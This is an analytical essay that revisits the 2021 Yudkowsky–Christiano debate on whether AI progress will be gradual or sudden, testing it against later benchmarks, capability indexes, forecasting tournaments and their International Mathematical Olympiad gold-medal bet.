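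On 4 November Yudkowsky offered a parable in which investors fund whichever animals run fastest. They put their money into cheetahs until very late, because humans become the fastest creatures only after accumulating enough knowledge to build machines. In this picture, general intelligence loses to specialised tools at every profitable task until it suddenly wins at all of them. Christiano answered that humans are useful to a cheetah breeder long before they can outrun a cheetah. The answer for AI depends on whether systems just short of general intelligence can help engineers design a better robot, because investors will notice if they can. The later success of AI coding assistants supports Christiano on this point, because companies pay billions for these general language models while people still direct the research.

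Bensinger raised a more basic doubt in a conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky and others. He said that whether some algorithm can reason like a scientist without much computing power is a fact about the physical world, which the commercial history of other inventions can't change. Even a perfectly efficient market can't price a discovery that nobody has made.

Shah defended the use of history. He argued that if new discoveries in many fields rarely have a large immediate impact, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and it probably applies to AI too. If one technology in 20 had such an impact, he would start from a probability of about 5% for AI and change it only when he learned something relevant. Learning that a new bomb depended on entirely new physics would have been a good reason to raise the figure, but Shah knew of nothing comparable about AI.

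Bensinger thought the human brain was comparable. He argued that once we know somebody is building a mind with human-like generality, a base rate for all technologies is the wrong starting point. Using one would be like entering a bookshop and worrying that it might not have a certain book because most shops don't sell books. The disagreement is therefore about whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do, and counting investors can't settle that. AI's progress since 2021 has come largely from bigger and more heavily trained descendants of GPT-3, which favours Shah's starting point but doesn't rule out a different, shorter route.

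Christiano had another reason to doubt that a small group with a better idea could overtake everyone else. He estimated that a year of progress in software is worth about as much as doubling the hardware. A group whose algorithm is two years ahead would only match a rival with four times as many chips, and the rival could buy those chips as soon as it took the threat seriously. Rivals could offset ordinary algorithmic leads this way, but not an idea worth a factor of a thousand, which would take ten doublings of hardware to match.

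### Where a field ends

A commenter on the November log objected that the explanation's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group built transformative AI with some "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't, and could explain away any other jump in the same way.

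Christiano replied by defining the field by the task instead of the technique. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing method for a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He granted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounted for a minority of progress. Under this definition, a jump still counts as evidence of sudden progress even if the method behind it was obscure.

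He expected that a new technology would usually start out worse than the old one and improve faster. In an important area, he thought, people notice it and invest heavily well before it takes the lead, as they had with solar power, early cars and deep learning. A forecaster can then plot the progress of both technologies as continuous curves and see roughly where they will cross. The main exception he allowed was a private project that puts in perhaps 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Outsiders would see a jump, although the developers had seen steady progress. This describes AlphaFold 2 well, but he expected such surprises to become smaller relative to the field.

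Another participant suggested separating how lumpy the available discoveries are from how much effort people put into finding them. On this view, progress looks smoother when a field is defined broadly, because jumps in its many subfields average out. The commenter found this convincing but replied that impact is very unevenly distributed. The Manhattan Project, for example, was a small part of military technology, and averaging it with everything else would hide what mattered about it.

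The same commenter also suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect reversed. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements attracts many people, because ordinary researchers can contribute and get paid. Most people stay away from a field that offers a few large improvements, because they can't make any progress there. Progress in crowded fields would then be smooth even if adding people did nothing to smooth it. This objection seems to me the most serious, because we can't answer it by comparing crowded fields with uncrowded ones. The better test is to see whether progress in a single field becomes smoother as investment in it grows.

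### EfficientZero

The Atari program EfficientZero became a test case in the debate on 3 November 2021, when Yudkowsky read about it. He and Christiano argued over whether it refuted the gradualist position. In his first message, Yudkowsky wrote that, if the claims were true, the result looked to him like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI".

In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program gets 100,000 steps of practice in each of 26 games. It chooses one action per step, and each step normally lasts four frames of video, so it practices each game for about two hours. (Yudkowsky wrote 100,000 frames instead of steps.) Researchers score each game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. In the version of the paper that the debaters read, Weirui Ye, Shaohuai Liu and colleagues reported a mean of 190% and a median of 116%.

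EfficientZero was a modified version of DeepMind's MuZero, which learns an internal model of a game and uses it to search ahead for good moves. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, estimates of future success and the moves its search ranks highest. These are a few numbers per step, which isn't much to learn from in two hours. EfficientZero also predicts its own internal description of the next frame and compares the prediction with the description it forms when that frame arrives. The description contains hundreds of numbers, so the program learns much more from each step. Beth Barnes, another participant in the conversation, found the idea so obvious that she was puzzled DeepMind hadn't tried it. She remembered people talking about it around 2018.

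Yudkowsky thought the case was important for three reasons. He saw learning to act by building a model of the world as the central approach to general AI at the time. DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero. The improvement also looked huge, although he said he couldn't yet tell how huge. MuZero had needed 20 billion frames to reach its best-known results, and even a more efficient version that replayed old frames had trained on 200 million.

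Shah noticed that the new scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best, which he called a big deal but not crazy. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores means little, just as a percentage fall in loss is a poor measure of how far GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. He wanted to know how much more practice the previous best program would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. Gwern guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much practice, and Christiano suspected that it would need more than that.

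Christiano's main answer was that the previous record belonged to SPR, not MuZero. A much smaller academic group had published SPR in 2020. SPR already predicted its own future internal descriptions but didn't search ahead, while MuZero searched but had a weaker way of learning to predict. EfficientZero combined SPR's prediction method with MuZero's search. Christiano thought that just joining the earlier methods would have beaten the record by a significant margin, and that an academic in the field would have said so if asked. Nobody had done it because search like MuZero's is difficult to implement, so few people had been trying hard to beat the record.

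He also guessed that the amount of practice needed had fallen by a factor of four in one year, two in the next and four in the latest, with EfficientZero. The first two years together give a factor of eight, or one and a half halvings a year. At that rate, a further factor of four would take 1.3 years, so EfficientZero was about four months early. If the real factor was ten, it was a little over a year early.

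Christiano treated three results as points on a trend: SimPLe (March 2019), the better of SPR (July 2020) and MuZero, and EfficientZero (October 2021). The published scores allow a check that doesn't rely on his guesses. The table applies AI Impacts' method to the benchmark's averages.

| Average | SimPLe | SPR | EfficientZero | Years early, straight line | Years early, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
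| Median | 14% | 42% | 116% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 44% | 70% | 190% | 5 | 1.6 |

None of these figures reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and a trend through two points is a weak basis for any of them. EfficientZero was clearly fast progress, but it wasn't a jump like the one in Go. Christiano went through the games one by one and found progress that was both significant and faster than trend on only about eight. He suspected that the researchers had concentrated on a few games that strongly affect the averages.

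Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano's view "has to either defy or excuse" a large jump. If the excuse was that nobody had pushed hard on the problem for two years, he wanted to record that his own view allowed the same thing to happen with general AI, which might come from a line of research that few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier.

Christiano rejected the choice, arguing that a fourfold improvement in one year becomes less likely as earlier progress gets slower and more people aim at the same target, but that its probability never reaches zero. If DeepMind had tried as hard as the new group and failed, he would have given the new group a 10% to 20% chance of big progress. Without such an effort by DeepMind, he found the progress less surprising. He added that an event with a 10% probability doesn't refute his view, and that anyone who counts it against him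 must also count the many cases in which researchers improve a record only modestly.

Ngo then pressed Christiano on DeepMind, which believed that learning from little experience was important for general AI and used Atari as a benchmark. Ngo argued that if progress is smooth because people are working towards general AI, DeepMind's failure to work on this problem counts against the theory. Christiano thought it about 50% likely that DeepMind found the benchmark uninteresting. He said that learning to see from two hours of an Atari game isn't much like anything humans do and has little economic relevance. Ngo asked why DeepMind had then put so much work into Atari, and Shah was fairly sure that some people there did care about the problem. Christiano didn't dispute this, but said it was weak evidence of how much effort DeepMind had made compared with a few academics.

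Yudkowsky asked whether it was a "load-bearing assumption" of the gradualist position that the research leading to world-shaking AI must be in the mainstream, and not in an odd corner with more profitable alternatives. Christiano said that something like it was. He ranked fields from less to more crowded: EfficientZero's, language models in 2016, computer vision in 2014, and then language models and computer vision in 2021. He expected the field around anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these. A big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be really surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work.

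Yudkowsky replied that if jumps on unprofitable benchmarks are weak evidence against Christiano's view, then smooth improvement on them is also weak evidence for it. Two weeks earlier, he had posted a graph that he counted as slight evidence for Christiano. His argument was right, and it removes much of the easy evidence for gradualism. Christiano answered only that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would prefer to make predictions.

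So far the mainstream assumption has held up. Language models have led AI since 2021, and many more people were already working on them than on Atari when Yudkowsky called Atari research the most important line of work.

### Progress since the money arrived

Christiano estimated that language modelling in 2021 was three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Chip makers sold about $550 billion of products that year, which implies between $55 million and $550 million for language models. Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. The premise that the path would become crowded and costly has therefore proved correct, and spending has risen so much that its effect on the smoothness of progress should be visible.

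The best long record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The table gives selected record scores.

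| Model or date | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Best model, June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.3 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.9 | 26 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The sharpest steps came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. If the earlier trend is the pace of the record-setters between GPT-4 and June 2024, the size of the first step is

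(135.9 − 130.0) / 3.3 − 0.23 = 1.6 years

At 8 points a year, it is only half a year. The two steps together come to 3.3 years or 1.1 years, depending on the rate. These are real surprises for anyone who relied on the trend, but they are much smaller than the jumps in Go and protein structure, and they came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the most crowded part of AI. Measured against a trend of about 15 points a year, GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks early.

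The change of rate matters more than any of these steps. A line of 8 points a year extended from June 2024 reaches about 148 in September 2026. The actual score was 167, which is 2.4 years ahead of that line, and no single model accounts for the difference. Shulman had allowed for this in 2021, when he said that he expected trends to change, and more often the further ahead one looks. In the same log, he said that huge kinks in the error curves for programming or university competition mathematics would show that Yudkowsky was right, if they came from a local discovery much bigger than the transformer and not from increased inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his view, but he didn't predict it for the next three years.

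Reasoning models arrived almost exactly three years later and improved most at mathematics and programming. They only partly fit Shulman's description, because their gains also came from using much more computation, both in training and when answering. Rival laboratories had similar models within months.

Comparing these numbers with the earlier cases seems to favour Christiano. AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend in a field of lone programmers, AlphaFold 2 about eight in a field of academic groups, and o1-preview at most 1.6 in a field with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. But measuring jumps in years of earlier progress exaggerates the contrast, because a year covers more progress when progress is fast. At 15 ECI points a year, a model would have to be 150 points above the trend to count as even a moderate discontinuity, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra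 was 41 points. The ECI also averages many benchmarks, which hides jumps in any one of them. It is good evidence that heavy investment hasn't produced large jumps in general ability, but weaker evidence that investment smooths progress, because there is no equally broad index from the years when AI was a small field.

METR measures something closer to usefulness. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. This is again a change of rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That gain would have taken five months longer at the older pace and about a month less at the newer one. METR corrected its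 method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so differences of a month or two mean little.

The horizons provide little evidence about the period since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. Models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours might get similar results. If a jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects had begun in mid-2026, these measurements probably would not have shown it.

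Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how fast a single ability can improve even in a crowded field. The benchmark consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

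This rise can't be expressed as years of earlier progress, because the benchmark had no earlier trend. The foundation had also designed it to be hard for existing models, so a low start was guaranteed. We can still check whether the last step was faster than the one before, but the result depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gain that arrived in six weeks would have taken more than four months at the March-to-July pace, so Astra was about three months early. On a log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the gain would have taken about five weeks at the March-to-July pace, so Astra was slightly late.

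The software used to run the test matters as much as the scale. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The difference between the two scores is larger than the whole gain from July to September. A company that already had a strong model could therefore have produced an apparent leap by changing the software around it, at very little cost compared with training.

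## What the participants predicted, and what happened

Capability indexes show how fast AI has improved since 2021, but they can't show who predicted it. Yudkowsky and Christiano had found little to bet on in September 2021, but that November they made one clear bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025.

### Why they found so little to bet on

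In a conversation with colleagues on 21 September, Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the price of computation, and the economic value of coding models in two, five and ten years. Yudkowsky could also name any other quantity. Christiano warned that he would forecast all of them by extending the trend.

Yudkowsky replied that any superforecaster could do that, and that he could too by asking one. He claimed no special knowledge of the next few years. If a benchmark already had two years of trend behind it, he wouldn't necessarily predict a break. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which. He said he could not have picked out Go in 2015, so to bet against Christiano that year he would have needed a portfolio of trends.

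Yudkowsky compared such a bet to buying options, contracts that pay out if a price moves sharply. He argued that if Christiano expected smooth progress, he should sell cheap insurance against sudden jumps. Christiano was probably willing to sell options on sharp rises in the stock market at better than market odds. But he also expected some trends to break upwards, so he had no reason to sell very cheaply. Cotra proposed counting the breaks in a basket of benchmarks and asked whether Yudkowsky would accept a basket of six. Christiano said he would take any bet that put a number on how often things break upwards. Yudkowsky first wanted to be sure that Christiano's forecasts differed from his own.

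Christiano later illustrated why a portfolio of questions would be useful. Suppose he gives each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the odds move towards Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happens, they move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6. Eight such questions could therefore have produced some evidence whatever happened, without Yudkowsky needing to know which event to expect, but the two never agreed on a set of eight.

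### The terms of the olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. About one in twelve wins gold. A group of researchers had proposed an IMO Grand Challenge for AI, and in November 2021 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of it being met by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky said the chance was at least 16%.

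Christiano first said that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was significantly more than five years away. He then gave it a 4% chance, which he raised to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. In February 2022 he set out the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest had to win gold within that contest's time limits. He took Yudkowsky's probability to be exactly 16%. A silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, because Christiano thought those much more likely.

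The stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of one forecaster over the other:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold
log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano if none does

Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. This normally meant problem 6, but he would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He worried that a program might solve some hard-looking problems by mechanical calculation. Yudkowsky made no forecast on this question.

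Readers disagreed about whether either number was sensible. One thought most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Another, who had helped choose problems for a harder contest, argued that existing programs could solve most olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra. The public betting market on the question was at 58% before one reader bet it down to 40%.

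### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the solutions. But people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and although the systems solved one problem within minutes, they took up to three days over the others (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). They therefore missed both the gold medal and the time limit.

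That year AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Neither system solved problem 3.

A year later, two general language models reached the gold threshold of 35 points. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, and Google followed two days later. Both models read the official problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limits, without internet access. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. According to OpenAI's statement, which Willison reproduces, three former IMO medallists graded each of its model's proofs and had to agree on the score. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs from Google's model.

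Shortly before the contest, Christiano had explained in a comment on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge the bet. He would accept a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold, with four and a half hours for each day's paper. A company could grade its own proofs if its conclusion looked defensible. It could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, and he would give it the benefit of the doubt if it made the attempt within a week.

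Both results appear to meet these terms. They would have failed the Grand Challenge's original requirement that the AI be open source before the contest, but Yudkowsky had objected to that requirement in 2021, and Christiano did not apply it. Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on gold. Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and the outcome favoured his scepticism, because the rule for choosing that problem selected problem 6 in 2025, which neither system solved.

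### How much the medal proves

If the bet is the only evidence, a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. Even this modest change may be too large. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 more reasonable, because neither man had studied the question carefully, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Both men had considered gold unlikely. The market's forecast, 45% in a copy from shortly before the result, was more accurate than either of theirs.

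Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early win would suggest that engineering effort matters more than he had thought, and gradual scaling less. He also wrote that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people working on it, so the bet would be a weak test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

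The way AI reached gold makes the result more surprising than Christiano's 8% forecast suggests. He had mainly expected that a theorem-proving program might get lucky in a year when 28 points were enough for gold, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. Language models won gold in a year when it took 35 points, though they failed to solve the hard combinatorics problem. Before the contest, Christiano had judged public progress in mathematics to be near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

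However, the result was not an obvious jump over earlier systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, described the olympiad as the latest in a series of tests that AI systems had passed in order of how long the problems take top humans. He estimated about 0.1 minutes per problem for the school-level test GSM8K, 1 minute for the MATH benchmark, 10 minutes for the American AIME exam, and 100 minutes for the olympiad.

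As on ARC-AGI-3, part of the apparent gap between models comes from the software around them. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tested publicly available models on the 2025 problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems when their software made it check and revise its proofs. At first, they gave it hints on two of the problems.

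The olympiad bet supports Yudkowsky on timing but gives little support to the discontinuity position. AI went from a slow, specialised system at silver level to fast, general ones at gold level in a year, and the silver result had already given people reason to expect gold.

### MATH and a small portfolio

Cotra proposed the MATH benchmark, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, as a test. In March 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. She suggested looking at how scores rose with model size, estimating how large future models would be, and checking whether their actual scores exceeded the trend.

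Language models beat the expected trend on the MATH benchmark by an enormous margin. Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues, who released the benchmark in 2021, had calculated that a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters if the trend in model size continued. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Both Cotra and Christiano had said that a big break in the relation between size and performance would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

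The break is weaker evidence against Christiano's view than it appears from those numbers. Google built Minerva by training an existing language model further on scientific and mathematical text, and let it write out its reasoning. Minerva scored 50% by generating many answers to each problem and choosing the most common, but only 34% with one attempt per problem. Christiano had warned that scores on hard problems stay flat before they rise, so he would not have extrapolated linearly from scores that were still close to zero. But he did not record a forecast for MATH that we could check.

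In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters for MATH and three other benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. The table compares the central forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the best results by that date, as Steinhardt reported them that summer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
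| MATH | Competition mathematics | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70% | 66% |

Steinhardt's four benchmarks are close to the portfolio Yudkowsky wanted, because Steinhardt chose them all before anyone knew which would improve. The results for MATH and MMLU were far above the forecast and outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Of the other two results, one was slightly above the forecast and one was below it. If the ranges were accurate and the benchmarks independent, the chance of at least two results above the top of the range would be 1.4%.

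But the benchmarks were not independent. MATH and MMLU both test language models, which were improving faster than the forecasters expected. If we treat the two as one, the chance of at least one surprise in four is about 19%, which is unremarkable. The size of the error on MATH is more striking. The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, so Minerva was roughly three years early.

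People closer to the research did no better than the forecasters. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than they did. Wei, then his doctoral student, predicted that models would score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei announced OpenAI's olympiad result that same month.

### Experts and superforecasters

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both treated superforecasters' views as the default to compare their own with. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists answered many of the same questions. In 2025 it compared their answers with what had happened. The next table shows the probability each group had given to AI doing at least as well as it did.

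| Question, for mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold at the IMO | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For a well-calibrated forecaster, this probability should average about 50% across many benchmarks. On the first three questions, it averaged 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was particular to AI.

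This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about superforecasters better than his disputed memory of their AlphaGo forecasts does. He had given an olympiad gold seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. But Christiano had given it more than three times their probability, and he had said in 2021 that he expected to beat them on most machine-learning questions, as he did on this one. Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure, so the tournament is evidence against cautious forecasts of AI progress in general more than against him in particular.

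### How fast AI crosses the human range

On 21 September Yudkowsky made what he called a weak general prediction that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as he thought it had from chess to Go. Christiano replied that he could forecast how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an IMO medallist. He expected this and similar transitions to take years, not decades.

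AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, and that Go programs took more than 30. The Go figure is a minimum, because programs may have reached beginner level well before the first good records. The difference is clearer over the last part of the range. Chess programs reached expert strength in the late 1970s and took about twenty more years to reach Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Go programs were at strong amateur level in 2012, by Christiano's account, and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie only about five years later. Christiano had said that programs in both games took decades to go from strong amateur to best human, which was wrong about Go.

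Hendrycks and his colleagues gave problems from MATH to two people. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90%. Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022. OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist's a little over two years later, in September 2024, with about 95% on a sample of 500 problems. Two people are too few for a reliable human comparison, but even measured from the 6.9% of March 2021, the rise past the medallist's score took only three and a half years.

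AI had not passed the best humans at the olympiad by July 2025. The two companies' models scored exactly the minimum for gold, while five contestants had perfect scores. But in about four years, AI had gone from failing to solve most school competition problems to earning a gold-medal score.

Both predictions fit these cases, so we can't use them to judge whose view was better. Yudkowsky had foreseen this problem. He worried that Katja Grace or someone else would collect the data and find that the times were shrinking, and that Christiano would then say he expected them to keep shrinking on the same trend.

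The pattern may not hold outside games and examinations. Several driverless cars completed a desert course in 2005, but Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, did not run a taxi service without drivers in a few cities until the 2020s. Christiano cited self-driving cars, along with translation and image recognition, as fields where progress was "a long slog". Errors do much more harm on the road than in a game, and developers can't generate millions of realistic journeys as easily as games of Go.

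### Forecasts for the wider economy

Christiano gave rough forecasts for 2024 in his November conversation with Yudkowsky. He put a one-in-three chance on Tesla having full self-driving by then, and a 10% chance on Waymo operating in about half of America's big cities if Tesla didn't. Neither happened. Tesla still required drivers to supervise its cars, and Waymo carried the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

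Christiano was roughly right about translation, expecting good real-time systems that were not yet built into ordinary video calls. He also expected Google to keep a reasonably large lead, but by 2024 general language models from other companies could compete with specialised translation systems. This fits Yudkowsky's hunch about what GPT-3's kind of training could do for translation, though the models came from well-funded laboratories, as Christiano expected, rather than from a neglected part of the field.

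They also disagreed about what would make language models much smarter. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 lacked something that only a big architectural innovation could supply. Christiano expected more layers to be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 fit Christiano's description better. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the design of its R1 model, a large transformer that it had trained with rewards for correct answers. R1 used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. Yudkowsky had been tempted in 2021 to call that a small change.

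Yudkowsky said that if spending on individual AI projects passed $50 billion, an outside observer should weakly suspect that the world was closer to Christiano's picture. He said a total of $10 trillion would favour Christiano by perhaps twenty to one. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The money may not all be spent, and the data centres also serve customers. Still, the investment points towards Christiano's view, as does the revenue from coding assistants, because Christiano had said that slow growth in AI would be evidence for Yudkowsky.

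One of Christiano's economic forecasts has been wrong so far. He expected the markup on Nvidia's chips to shrink, but the company's gross margin rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to about 75% in 2025, so the average price went from just under three times the cost of production to about four times.

Christiano's best-known prediction, that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one, is still undecided. Output is growing by about 3% a year, as both men expected at this stage. In the comments on the olympiad bet, Christiano offered a weaker version, giving a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. That would raise output by at least 46%, rather than doubling it. Like the bet on growth he offered in 2021, this one gave Yudkowsky almost no way to win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

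Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what could not happen before the four-year doubling, so that Christiano's view could be shown wrong sooner. Christiano named factories that build factories in less than two years, and automated researchers able to run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. He allowed that these might appear at the start of the doubling. The second prediction is already in some doubt, because AI agents can write the code for many such experiments and run them while world growth remains ordinary. But people still choose most of the questions and check the results, so it is not yet clear that the prediction has failed.
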